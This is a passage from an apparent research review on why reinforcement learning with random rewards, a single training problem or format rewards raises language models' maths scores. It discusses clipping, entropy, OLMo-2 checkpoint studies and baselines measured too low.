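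The training runs by Chen and colleagues are better evidence. When they repeated the random-reward training several times with and without clipping, accuracy on MATH-500 often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. The clipping argument predicts the reverse. The result also conflicts with the original experiment, in which accuracy rose with clipping on. The prompts may explain some of the difference. Both ask for the final answer in a box, but Shao and colleagues used the official Qwen2.5-Math prompt, while Chen and colleagues used their training software's default. Qwen2.5-Math is so sensitive to prompts that a change of wording could alter which habits training can strengthen.

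Results from OLMo-2 also show that gains do not require clipping. In one set of 55 runs by Mao and colleagues, no token ever left the permitted range, so the rule never took effect. Five of the 15 random-reward runs with groups of four rollouts nevertheless gained more than ten points, and one went from 16.0% to 85.5%. (None of the 15 runs with groups of eight did so, but a larger exploratory set of runs showed no such contrast.)

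Clipping does make training more stable. Chen and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on the output of its reasoning model R1, with random rewards and no clipping. In the first 100 steps, its MATH-500 accuracy climbed by 11 points, from 65.6% to 76.6%. About 50 steps later, the gradients became enormous and accuracy collapsed. El Mansouri and colleagues, whose experiment Gupta and Joshi include in their survey, flipped some of the rewards at random and found that restoring clipping raised the score by about six points. Clipping may prevent a collapse for long enough that a run shows a gain, which could be part of why Shao and colleagues got such consistent results with clipping on.

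### Certainty without accuracy

Another way to describe what clipping does is through entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible responses. If the possibilities have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Entropy is zero when one response is certain and highest when all are equally likely. Qwen2.5-Math-7B initially used code 65% of the time, so the choice between code and words alone had an entropy of about 0.93 bits. After training with random rewards, the model used code 95.6% of the time, and the entropy of that choice fell to about 0.26 bits.

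Several research groups have reported that training a model to lower its own entropy, with no answer key, improves its mathematics, so clipping might raise accuracy by lowering entropy. Chen and colleagues confirmed that, under random rewards, the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. Their analysis of a choice between two options helps explain the rise. Without clipping, random updates tend to lower entropy if the more likely option has a probability below 0.824 and to raise it if the probability is higher, because a model that is already nearly certain can mostly only become less certain.

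Accuracy improved in some runs where entropy rose and in others where it fell, so greater certainty cannot be the cause of the gains. Whether greater certainty helps depends on what the model becomes certain of. When Chen and colleagues replaced the training questions with harder ones from past AIME contests, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fluctuated for 20 passes through the data without much improvement. R1-Distill-Llama-8B and QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model from Alibaba, improved steadily in the early passes on the same questions, likely because these stronger models already put most of their probability on correct solutions.

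### Do stronger models gain more?

Chen and colleagues turn this observation into a simple model. Let n of the G rollouts in a group be correct. Subtract the group's average reward from each reward, and add up the results for the correct rollouts. With correct rewards the total is n(G − n)/G. With random rewards it is zero on average. They call the shortfall damage, so that

average damage = n(G − n)/G

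variance of the damage = n(G − n)/(4G)

In a group of 16 rollouts with eight correct, the average damage is 4 and its standard deviation is 1. With 14 correct, the average is 1.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.66. The damage is smaller and varies less when a model is usually right, and the authors infer that such a model is more likely to improve.

The fluctuations match the paper's observation that accuracy curves are smoother for models near 70% than for models near 50%, but the inference about improvement is weaker. The damage is a shortfall relative to training with correct rewards, not relative to the model before training. It is small for a strong model because the model would have learned little from correct rewards. Nothing in the formula implies that accuracy will rise above its starting point. The formula is also symmetrical, so the damage is 1.75 for a model with two correct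 rollouts out of 16 and for a model with 14. The paper does show that in a strong model, a smaller share of the damage comes from groups where rewarded wrong responses outnumber unrewarded correct ones. That is a reason to expect random rewards to hurt strong models less, but not a reason to expect strong models to improve.

Their experiments do extend the effect beyond Qwen. With clipping on, R1-Distill-Llama-8B improved under random rewards by an amount comparable to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whereas Shao and colleagues had found that ordinary Llama models stayed flat or got worse. The small Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not achieve similar gains. (The distilled Llama is not a clean test of whether the model had already seen the test questions, since the authors note signs of this in both of the models it derives from.)

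When more models are compared, starting accuracy is a poor predictor of how a model responds to random rewards. The OLMo-2 checkpoint that started at 13.5% gained 26.8 points on average, while a version of OLMo 3 that started at 86% on GSM8K lost most of its ability.

### Narrow and broad sets of prompts

The OLMo 3 result comes from Clay and colleagues, who asked whether the effect of random rewards depends on the questions used in training. They gave each response a random number between 0 and 1 as its reward, instead of tossing a coin. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B either on a narrow set of 100 problems from DeepScaleR or on a broad set of 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and a chatbot. After the narrow training, the model did better on MATH and AMC questions, as in the original experiment. After the broad training, it improved very little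 on MATH and got worse on AMC. Entropy stayed low throughout the narrow run but jumped at the first step of the broad run and remained high.

For OLMo 3, the broad set had 10,000 prompts, split equally among mathematics, programming and instruction-following. Clay and colleagues started from the pretrained model, the model after SFT, and the model after a further stage of training on pairs of better and worse responses. Entropy rose in all three, but later in the models that had more training beforehand. In the SFT model, it rose at about step 400, as scores on every test collapsed.

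The narrow set of 100 mathematics prompts did more selective damage to the same SFT model:

| Test | What it covers | Before | After about 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | grade-school mathematics | 86% | about 32% |
| MMLU | multiple-choice questions in many subjects | about 65% | about 62% |
| IFEval | following precise instructions | about 79% | about 77% |

Clay and colleagues propose that random rewards go most often to a model's usual responses because the model samples those most often. In their account, training on a narrow set of prompts strengthens the model's usual way of doing mathematics, which is good in Qwen2.5-Math. Training on a broad set rewards all kinds of behaviour at once, and the model gradually loses what it has learned. The first step has the same gap as the easy explanation about correct answers, because in GRPO a response that comes up often also gets more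 of the penalties.

The explanation also doesn't fit OLMo 3 well. Its entropy fell slightly in the narrow run, so it became a little more certain. If it had only become more certain of its usual answers, its accuracy on GSM8K should have stayed near 86%, which is how often those answers were right. Instead its accuracy fell to 32%, so its usual answers must have changed. Clay and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends on the model's initial accuracy, but OLMo 3 started with a far higher score on GSM8K than Qwen2.5-Math-7B had on MATH-500. The training problems may have been much harder than GSM8K, in which case OLMo 3's initial accuracy on them would have been lower than 86%.

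The experiments show that the prompts matter a great deal, but it is less clear which property matters, because the narrow and broad sets differ in size and subject as well as in breadth. Training on only 100 prompts repeats each one many times, and the authors think that this repetition drives the effect. Repetition cannot be essential for the gain in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, because Shao and colleagues drew 19,200 questions in all from the full DeepScaleR collection. It is more likely that the prompts need to keep to one subject.

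### The same responses and rewards for two models

All these experiments compare whole models, so they don't separate two possible causes. One model may gain more from random rewards than another because it produces better responses to train on, or because it reacts differently to the same responses. Mao and colleagues used a swap to separate these causes.

The researchers took two checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of ordinary pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. Each checkpoint wrote four responses to each of 500 synthetic arithmetic problems. The researchers stored the responses, assigned rewards by coin toss, and then trained each checkpoint on each set of responses. For a given set, both checkpoints saw identical text and rewards. The researchers repeated the procedure 16 times with new responses and tosses, and tested each trained model on 200 other problems.

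| Responses written by | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Mean gain in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | Pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The mid-training checkpoint gained more than the other checkpoint from either set of responses. Both checkpoints trained on the same number of wrongly rewarded responses, so the quality of the responses cannot explain the difference between them. The account by Chen and colleagues must therefore also include some property of the model being trained. Their account may still explain why the mid-training checkpoint gained more from its own responses than from the other checkpoint's. The swap also used no clipping, so the run that reached 80.0% is another example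 of a large gain without clipping.

The evidence for a larger gain is weaker than the table suggests. Only one of the six statistical tests planned in advance remained significant after correction for multiple testing. It showed that, with responses from the pretraining checkpoint, the mid-training checkpoint changed more, whether up or down (13.6 points on average, against 1.8).

The results also depend on the scoring method. The pretraining checkpoint often answers a question, then makes up another one and answers that too, so the scorer may pick a number from the wrong part. When Mao and colleagues ignored everything after the start of a new question, the pretraining checkpoint's accuracy before training was 41.5% instead of 2.5%, and the mid-training checkpoint's was 14.5%. On this scoring, the pretraining checkpoint lost between 13 and 20 points on average, and the mid-training checkpoint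 gained about 24. The two checkpoints still respond very differently to identical training, but the pretraining checkpoint no longer appears unaffected by it, and it starts out more accurate than the mid-training checkpoint.

### Training on prompts with no question in them

Mao and colleagues then removed the mathematics from the training prompts. In one condition, they replaced each question with a string of random tokens but kept the instruction to solve the maths problem, show the reasoning and give the answer on a marked line. In the other, the entire prompt was random tokens. Both conditions used random rewards and were tested on real questions. Each had 32 runs, starting from an OLMo-2 checkpoint 50 billion tokens into mid-training that had an accuracy of 20.5%.

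Without the instruction, almost nothing happened: every run ended between 14.5% and 23.0%. With it, half of the runs changed by more than ten points. Four gained that much, and the best reached 68.5%. Eight fell to 5% or below. The mean at the end was 17.5%, lower than at the start. A maths instruction followed by gibberish can therefore be enough for a large gain, but it is more likely to bring a loss. The difference in how much the model changed is statistically very strong, whereas four gains against none could be chance. (The random strings also differed somewhat. Those without the instruction contained no digits and no words such as "solve".)

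Runs with real questions did no better than runs with gibberish. Of the 32 runs that used the original arithmetic problems, three gained more than ten points and 15 fell to 5% or below. The highest score overall, 86.5%, came from a run whose prompts combined the maths instruction with unrelated MMLU questions.

Results were better for Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose Qwen model that showed no clear gain from random rewards in the original study. With the instruction and random tokens, the average gain was 6.6 points. Four of eight runs gained more than ten points and the best reached 91.5%, but another fell to zero. Without the instruction, all eight runs stayed between 43% and 51%.

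These results fit the finding by Clay and colleagues that the subject of the prompts matters. An instruction to solve a maths problem makes the model write as it does about mathematics, even when there is no problem to solve. Random updates then change that way of writing and can improve or worsen it. When the prompt is pure gibberish, the updates change the parameters by a similar amount but have little effect on the behaviour that the test measures.

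### When in training random rewards begin to work

To see when a model becomes responsive, Mao and colleagues trained 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B on synthetic arithmetic, running each checkpoint four times with correct rewards and eight times with random ones. They describe three stages, which they call dormant, receptive and autodidactic (self-taught). The table shows the best run's final accuracy in brackets.

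| Checkpoint | Accuracy before | Mean gain, correct rewards | Mean gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining, 34 billion tokens | 0.5% | 0.4 (2.0%) | 0.5 (2.0%) |
| End of pretraining, 3,896 billion tokens | 2.5% | 79.5 (90.5%) | 4.3 (13.0%) |
| 5 billion tokens into mid-training | 13.5% | 85.9 (100.0%) | 26.8 (77.5%) |

Neither correct nor random rewards help when runs start from early pretraining checkpoints. From later pretraining checkpoints, correct rewards produce large gains while random ones do little. From mid-training checkpoints, random rewards can produce large gains too. Of the 96 random-reward runs from mid-training checkpoints, 15 ended at 50% or above, compared with none of the 200 from pretraining checkpoints.

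Random rewards produced large gains from only some mid-training checkpoints, and not in every run. Four of the eight runs produced nearly all of the 26.8-point average, and the mean gain exceeded ten points at only three of the 12 checkpoints. The lowest mean, a loss of 11.8 points, came from a checkpoint just 8 billion tokens after the one with the highest. Mid-training therefore made extreme outcomes much more common, but the gain averaged over all 12 checkpoints was about 3.7 points, slightly less than the 4.3 at the end of pretraining.

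The average result was even worse on a second task, in which the model had to look up where invented people lived from a list of facts in the prompt. At 5 billion tokens into mid-training, the best random-reward run reached 81.0%, up from 55.0%. The other seven got worse, and the mean fell to 18.2%.

Random updates can undo an improvement as easily as they produce one, and large gains often failed to last. Of the mid-training runs on arithmetic, 35 reached 50% or above at some point, but only 15 ended at or above that level. In a small related experiment, the researchers gave correct rewards for the first 50 steps and random ones for the remaining 450. Three of the five runs kept a large gain. The other two had reached 78.5% and 90.5% by step 100, but ended at 1.0% and 3.0%.

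Other models showed parts of the same sequence. OLMo-3 7B responded to random rewards only late in mid-training, with a mean gain of about 18 points and large gains in four of eight runs. SmolLM2 1.7B began to improve with correct rewards but not with random ones. Supervised training produced a similar order in OLMo-2, where training on full worked solutions became effective at earlier checkpoints than training on solutions with the numbers hidden. Since supervised training has neither clipping nor group advantages, this suggests that the order reflects the model's development more than the RL algorithm. However, the two supervised procedures were not closely matched with the RL runs.

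It remains unclear what the gains consist of. The main scorer accepts a correct number almost anywhere in the response. Under a stricter scorer that also requires the answer on its own marked line, all 15 successful runs score below 50%, and 11 score zero. In the example that Mao and colleagues print, the model correctly works out the change for a purchase in two plain sentences but never writes the marker. The gain is therefore more than a scoring artifact, but it could come largely from dropping an awkward style of answer that had caused errors. Mao and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, saying that the model may simply have learned a better way of producing answers it could already work out.

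### What the reward cannot have taught

Mao and colleagues also prove a theorem about training with random rewards. If each reward is an independent random draw, then once the question and the training history are fixed, the reward has no statistical connection with whether the response is correct. In the notation of information theory,

I(reward; correctness | history, question) = 0

The theorem also covers the whole training run. If we train the same model twice, with the same random draws but different answer keys, the first responses will be the same in both runs. The rewards will also be the same because they don't depend on the key, so the first updates will be the same too. The same argument applies to every later step, so both runs produce the same trained model.

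This rules out information from the rewards about which answers are right as a source of the gain. The theorem does not show that random rewards help, since it applies equally to the runs that collapsed. It also does not show that the model had the complete ability before training. A model can still learn from the prompts and its own responses during training, and under the theorem it could also have combined existing skills by chance.

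The guarantee no longer holds once someone uses the test scores to choose a run. Picking the best of eight runs adds at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, but a few bits can make a large difference to the score. At the checkpoint with the 26.8-point average, the final scores ranged from 2.5% to 77.5%. This is a good reason to judge random rewards by their mean across runs. The researchers also used 1,224 exploratory runs to help choose their learning rate, and the scores of those runs depended on correct answers.

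### How far the accounts fit together

The explanation based on the prompts and the one based on the state of the model are compatible and largely complementary. The prompts determine which behaviour the random updates disturb, and the state of the model determines how much the disturbance changes and whether the model can reach a better behaviour. Clipping steadies training and may add a bias towards existing behaviour, but it is not a necessary cause of the gains, because both OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5-Math made large gains without it.

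Each account leaves something unexplained. The clipping argument does not explain why some runs by Chen and colleagues did better with clipping off. Their model of damage explains why strong models suffer less, but not why any model improves. Clay and colleagues show that the choice of prompts matters, but their idea that training strengthens what the model already does is hard to reconcile with the collapse of OLMo 3. Mao and colleagues do not identify the property that makes one checkpoint more responsive than another, or explain why the effect appears at some checkpoints but not at neighbouring ones.

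The most important gap concerns Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In OLMo-2, the effect of random rewards looks like chance, with a few large gains and many losses. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved at every non-zero reward probability that Shao and colleagues tried, from 0.1% to 70%, and luck alone doesn't produce results that regular. Clipping might push the updates in a consistent direction in that set-up. Alternatively, the default prompt may make this model perform so poorly that most disturbances help. If so, random updates would usually improve the model for the same reason that meaningless placeholder text does.

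Changing the prompt and turning off clipping can help distinguish the two explanations. If the gain appears only because the default prompt is poor, random rewards should add little when training and testing both start from the best available prompt, whether clipping is on or off. If the gain comes from the direction clipping gives the updates, it should persist with the better prompt and disappear, on average over many seeds, when clipping is off.

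## Training on a single example

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B repeatedly on a single problem. Unlike random rewards, theirs depended on whether the answer was right. The model's score on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score it reached when trained on 1,209 problems that included that one. Its average over six mathematics tests rose from 17.6% to 35.7% with one problem and to 35.9% with 1,209.

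A batch in this training normally holds 128 different problems, but here it held 128 copies of the same one. The model answered each copy eight times, producing 1,024 rollouts per step for up to 2,000 steps, so the method needs fewer problems but not less computation.

To choose the problem, the researchers first trained the model on all 1,209 problems for 500 steps and recorded its accuracy on each one in every pass. They then ranked the problems by how much that accuracy varied. The ranking did not matter much. They trained the model separately on each of 14 problems from the top, middle and bottom of the list, and 12 of them raised its MATH-500 score by at least 28 points.

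The reported gains are somewhat overstated. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 20 steps and reported the one with the best test average. They also stored the trained checkpoints at a higher numerical precision than the published base model. At that higher precision, the untrained model scored 39.6% instead of 36.0%. According to a later audit, the baseline was too low for other reasons too. These issues also affect the run with 1,209 problems, so the two runs still match.

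### A problem the model could almost solve

In the top-ranked problem, the pressure P of wind on a sail is proportional to the product of the sail's area A and the cube of the wind's velocity V, so P = kAV³ for some constant k. When the wind blows at 8 miles per hour, the pressure on 2 square feet of sail is 4 pounds. The task is to find the wind velocity at which the pressure on 4 square feet is 32 pounds.

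k = 4 / (2 × 8³) = 1/256

V³ = 32 × 256 / 4 = 2048, so V ≈ 12.699

The answer key has 12.8, which is slightly wrong. When Wang and colleagues sampled 128 responses from the base model, 57.8% gave 12.7 or 12.70, and only 6.3% gave 12.8. Most responses therefore already solved the problem, and the reward at first went to about one in sixteen, those that got the cube root slightly wrong in the right way. All that the model learned about this particular problem was a worse value for a cube root. Yet its MATH-500 score rose to 72.8% and its six-test average to 35.0%. (The headline figures of 73.6% and 35.7% belong to another problem, about a line crossing a circle, which the base model solved in 21.9% of 128 attempts.)

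The gains extended beyond the topic of the training problem. Training on the sail problem, which is algebra, raised accuracy on MATH-500's number theory questions from 24.2% to 79.0% and on its geometry questions from 39.0% to 56.1%. Training on one of the number theory problems raised number theory accuracy to only 66.1%, whereas training on a precalculus problem raised it to 82.3%.

Training on the circle problem also raised scores on ARC, a collection of multiple-choice science questions from school exams. The score rose from 48.0% to 55.8% on ARC's easier part and from 30.2% to 33.4% on its harder part, though the second gain is small enough to be chance. Training on the 1,209 problems lowered the score on the easier part to 42.2%. The circle problem contains no biology or chemistry, so any science the model used in its answers came from pretraining.

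### Test scores that rise after the problem is mastered

By step 100, the model was already solving its one training problem nearly every time, but its test scores kept rising. With the sail problem, its average across the six tests rose another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. With the circle problem, the average rose 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000, more than half of that run's total gain. Wang and colleagues call this post-saturation generalization.

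The model overfit only after about 1,400 steps, when its responses to the sail problem turned into long stretches of multilingual gibberish with the correct calculation mixed in. Its responses to test questions stayed readable, and at step 1,860 the model scored 74.0% on MATH-500.

The updates continue even after every rollout is correct because the training objective includes a small bonus for higher entropy. The bonus keeps the model trying variations, and some of them fail. A single failure in a group of eight has an advantage of about −2.65, and the seven successes get about +0.38 each. Even at 99.5% accuracy, about five of the 128 groups in each step would contain a failure. Without the entropy bonus, scores improved little after step 150.

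Wang and colleagues suggest that the entropy term makes the model explore, while the reward penalises any exploration that stops it from solving the one training problem. Nobody has tested this directly, but it would explain why these runs were steadier than the random-reward runs on OLMo-2, where nothing prevented an update from ruining the model's arithmetic. Wang and colleagues rule out a resemblance to grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and generalises only much later. Grokking depends heavily on weight decay, a pressure towards smaller parameters, and weight decay made almost no difference here.

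Late gains of this size may be specific to this set-up. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained the same model on eight problems. Its training reward levelled off at step 302, by which point it had gained 29.7 points on MATH-500. It gained at most another 1.5 points after that, possibly because their training objective has no entropy term.

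### The format share of the gain

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B put a final answer in the required box in only about 60% of its responses on MATH-500, and about 40% of its responses ended in repetition. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the training with a format reward. They also trained the model on a shortened version of the sail problem that asked only for the cube root of 2048. In another test, they skipped training and put the sail problem and the model's own solution in the prompt as an example.

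| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH-500 | Six-test average |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| Sail problem and solution in the prompt, no training | 59.0% | 25.5% |
| Entropy term alone, 20 steps | 63.4% | 25.0% |
| Format reward, sail problem | 65.4% | 29.2% |
| Format reward, 1,209 problems | 65.0% | 28.7% |
| Correct-answer reward, cube root only | 65.4% | 30.0% |
| Correct-answer reward, sail problem | 72.8% | 35.0% |
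| Correct-answer reward, 1,209 problems | 73.6% | 35.9% |

With the sail problem, the format reward reproduced 29.4 of the 36.8 points gained on MATH-500 (80%) and 11.6 of the 17.4 points gained on the six-test average (67%). The shares for the 1,209 problems are nearly as high, at 77% and 61%. Training on one problem therefore matched training on 1,209 largely because both runs fixed the same formatting fault, which hardly requires varied questions.

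Excluding the gain from the format reward, training on the sail problem alone still produced more than four-fifths of the improvement from training on the 1,209 problems. The remaining gains were 7.4 points on MATH-500 and 5.8 on average for the sail problem, and 8.6 and 7.2 for the 1,209 problems.

The gain attributed to format includes more than putting correct answers in boxes. When QwQ-32B judged the responses and ignored the boxes, the base model scored 35.8%, almost the same as before, so it had not merely been leaving correct answers outside the box. Under either scorer, accuracy rose to about 70% by step 60, as the share of boxed answers reached 97%. The model was finishing solutions where it had previously given up or begun repeating itself. The format reward may also have changed how the model solved problems, since the gain from such a reward in the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B depended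 on writing code. The 67% is best understood as the share of the gain that required no information about correct answers.

The rest of the gain seems to depend on having a problem with several steps. The cube root was the hardest part of the sail problem for the base model, yet training on it alone did barely better than the format reward. The additional gain came from including the steps the model could already do, which were setting up the equation and finding k. This is easier to explain if training strengthened a way of working through problems than if it taught the missing step.

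The training label also affects the result. Wang and colleagues changed the answer key for the sail problem and recorded the best MATH-500 score in each run. The original answer, 12.8, gave 74.8%, and the more accurate 12.7 gave 73.4%, so the small error did no harm. When the label was a huge number that the model never guessed, no answer was rewarded and the score was 64.4%. The score was lowest, at 57.0%, when the label was 4, a wrong answer that the base model sometimes gave and could learn to repeat.

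In the larger set, random wrong labels on 60% of the problems lowered the six-test average only from 35.9% to 34.6%. With 90% wrong, the average fell to 31.2%, below the 35.0% from training on the sail problem alone, even though about 120 problems still had correct labels.

### Entropy without any reward

The model almost never earned a reward on two of the 14 problems, one because its label was wrong and the other because it was too hard. Training on the first still raised the model's MATH-500 score by 18.0 points, and training on the second raised it by 9.0. To find out why, Wang and colleagues trained the model on the entropy term alone, with no reward. After 20 steps, its MATH-500 score rose 27.4 points, from 36.0% to 63.4%. With further training, the score fell to zero as the output became random.

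The entropy term contains no information about mathematics, so this gain has to be elicitation. The authors suspect that it comes from better formatting, since the format reward gives a similar result. A likely mechanism is that a model stuck in a loop is almost certain of its next token, and making it less certain helps it escape. The other models only partly fit this explanation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which repeated itself about half as often, gained 6.2 points. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained 7.0 points, although only about 2% of its responses ended in repetition.

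### Stronger models, weaker models and harder tasks

A good example in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score nearly as much as training did. With the sail problem and a solution in the prompt, the model's average across six tests rose from 22.4% to 37.4%. Training on the same problem raised it to 40.2%, so the prompt alone produced 84% of the gain. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the prompt produced 45% of the gain. The four examples that Qwen's developers supply for this purpose slightly lowered the larger model's score.

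If one-problem training mostly brings out abilities that a model gained in pretraining but doesn't use, it should do little for a model that has already had similar training. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, Alibaba's fine-tuned version, started at 35.6%, about what the base model scored after training on the sail problem. Training on the sail problem raised the Instruct model's score by 1.5 points, and training on the 1,209 problems raised it by 2.6. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReSI-Math*, found similarly small gains in a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. Training on a randomly chosen problem raised its average on four tests from 53.23% to 53.31%, and training on a carefully selected one raised it to 54.16%.

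The method also fails where the base model is weak. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on single problems in mathematics and logic. They predicted that results would depend on "model-task alignment", measured by the model's pass@k on a task before training. The tests included SynLogic (synthetic logic puzzles), BBH (multi-step reasoning tasks) and the Operation part of KOR-Bench, a benchmark designed to require little prior knowledge.

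| Test | Qwen: before | One problem | Full set | Llama: before | One problem | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 40.8% | 65.2% | 71.0% | 32.5% | 30.3% | 38.6% |
| Operation | 27.2% | 69.2% | 82.4% | 60.4% | 69.2% | 76.0% |
| SynLogic | 1.5% | 0.8% | 42.6% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 21.0% |
| BBH | 45.2% | 39.9% | 62.7% | 38.6% | 34.4% | 49.1% |

The "one problem" columns use problems selected by the variance ranking. Training on one randomly chosen problem instead brought Qwen to between 58.7% and 63.0% on MATH-500. The Operation results are useful because both models improved on those questions, and Wu and colleagues found no sign that either model had seen them before.

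The failure on SynLogic is limited evidence because the models never solved the selected logic problem at the start, so training had no success to reinforce. Wu and colleagues then tried two easier puzzles, one that Qwen initially solved in five of 16 attempts and one that it solved in one of 16. Both models soon mastered these puzzles and improved on others of the same type, but not on other types. In mathematics, by contrast, training on one problem had improved performance on every topic. This suggests that the breadth of that gain reflects how much the model already knew.

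Rahman and colleagues tested the role of earlier training by changing it. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct mastered eight mathematics problems within 55 steps, much faster than Qwen, but gained only 10.8 points on MATH-500. Many of its correct answers came after reasoning that did not support them, according to a language model acting as judge, which suggests memorisation. The researchers then trained the pretrained Llama model on 52 billion more tokens of mathematics and fine-tuned it on worked reasoning. This version learned more slowly from the eight problems but improved much more on the tests. Fine-tuning on the same questions without the reasoning did not have this effect. The benefit a model gets from a few problems can thus depend on its training before RL.

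In *One Sample to Rule Them All*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) extended this work by training Qwen2.5-7B on a single prealgebra problem. Its average score across mathematics, the sciences and other subjects rose from 6.4% to 29.2%, compared with 19.5% after training on the MATH collection. But the base model scored only 5.1% in biology, worse than guessing on multiple-choice questions, so it was probably failing to give usable answers. Putting the prealgebra problem in the prompt raised the biology score to 40.3%, and training on the problem raised it to 51.7%.

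### Does one example mean that nothing was learned?

Wang and colleagues regard their result as strong evidence that base models can already reason well, because "a single example provides almost no additional knowledge". That claim is hard to dispute if knowledge means facts and theorems, since a model cannot learn number theory from a question about a sail.

The model may still have learned something, because training supplies much more than the question. Each rollout also receives a reward. At the start, when 6.3% of responses to the sail problem are correct, each reward carries up to 0.34 bits of information, or about 350 bits per step over 1,024 rollouts. At 99.5% accuracy, the limit is still about 46 bits per step. Over a thousand steps or more, the upper limit is tens of thousands of bits. The rewards only distinguish the model's attempts that end in 12.8 from those that don't. But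 those attempts also differ in whether they set out the steps, check the result and finish. The rewards could therefore teach a habit that is useful on other problems, and perhaps a new combination of steps the model already knew.

On-policy distillation shows that the number of training questions can be a poor measure of how much a model learns. A student model writes responses, and a teacher model gives feedback on every token. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II*, found that training on one question closed most of the gap between student and teacher, and that a question the student never solved worked as well as one it always solved. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that one question closed 69% of the gap, which was 87% of the gain from 17,000 questions, and that prompts with no content worked nearly as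 well. The information came from the teacher, and a right-or-wrong reward conveys far less, so the comparison shows that a model can learn from one question but not that this happened on the sail problem.

There is also evidence that a model can improve on new problems without being given any correct answers. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) describes an experiment that rewarded Qwen3-1.7B-Base for agreeing with its own preferred answers. The researchers trained it separately on six problems for which those answers were mostly wrong, yet its answers to two unseen problems still went from wrong to right. Training had only strengthened the model's existing preferences, which happened to be correct for those two. Two problems are a very small sample, but the result shows that improvement on unseen problems is not by itself a sign of learning.

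It is unclear what produced the 5.8 points of improvement from the sail problem that the format reward did not reproduce. Wang and colleagues report accuracy per attempt, which cannot show whether the base model would have found the same solutions with more tries. Rahman and colleagues found that the gains from training on eight problems persisted when each model had up to 16 attempts per question. This makes the base model's unreliability less likely to explain all of the gains, but 16 attempts are very few compared with the thousands of rollouts used in training.

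Training on more problems does seem to help on hard questions. *Beyond Variance* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on sets of different sizes and tested it on AIME 2025. The set of 1,209 problems gave better results than sets of two at every number of attempts, so training on one or two problems had not brought out everything that RL could get from the model.

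## Output format and baselines measured too low

The gain from training is measured against the score before training, and several faults can make that score too low. The model may put the right answer in a place the scoring program doesn't check. It may ramble until it reaches the length limit. Or the prompt may wrap the question in a template (fixed surrounding text) unlike anything in the model's pretraining data. RL can fix all three faults without improving the reasoning. In the experiments with the sail problem, a reward for format alone produced between two-thirds and four-fifths of the gain.

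### Right answers that the scorer misses

Suppose a model solves 70 of 100 problems but puts only 45 of those answers in the box that the scorer reads. Its score is 45%. During RL, a correct answer outside the box earns 0, like a wrong one, so GRPO pushes the model towards using the box. If the model then boxes all 70 correct answers, its score rises by 25 points, though it solves no more problems than before.

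Training often changes both things at once. Say the trained model solves 74 problems and boxes 72 of the answers. Of the 27-point gain, 23 points come from the fall in missed answers, from 25 to 2, and four from newly solved problems. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, did this subtraction for real models on GSM8K. They scored the same responses with two programs. The strict one accepted only a number after a marker of four hash signs, and the lenient one fell back on the last number in the response if the marker was missing. Then

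strict gain = (missed before − missed after) + lenient gain

| Model and prompt | Strict score, before → after | From fewer missed answers | Lenient gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, default prompt | 11.1% → 75.4% | 59.7 | 4.6 |
| Same model, reworded prompt | 54.4% → 74.5% | 16.1 | 3.9 |
| Same model, one worked example | 55.5% → 72.3% | 13.1 | 3.6 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, default prompt | 65.6% → 85.4% | 15.8 | 4.1 |
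| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, default prompt | 77.7% → 91.6% | 14.1 | −0.2 |

The small Qwen model's strict gain was 64 points or about 17 to 20, depending on the prompt, while its lenient gain stayed near four. The lenient program can misgrade a response, because the last number may not be the model's answer. But in three settings where people checked the responses, the strict gain was again larger than the gain in correct answers.

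Pretrained models are especially easy to misjudge because they continue text instead of trying to answer. *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) describes a model that continued a question with a wrong option and then explained, as a teacher might, why that option was wrong. A program that takes the first letter as the model's answer would record an error in reasoning.

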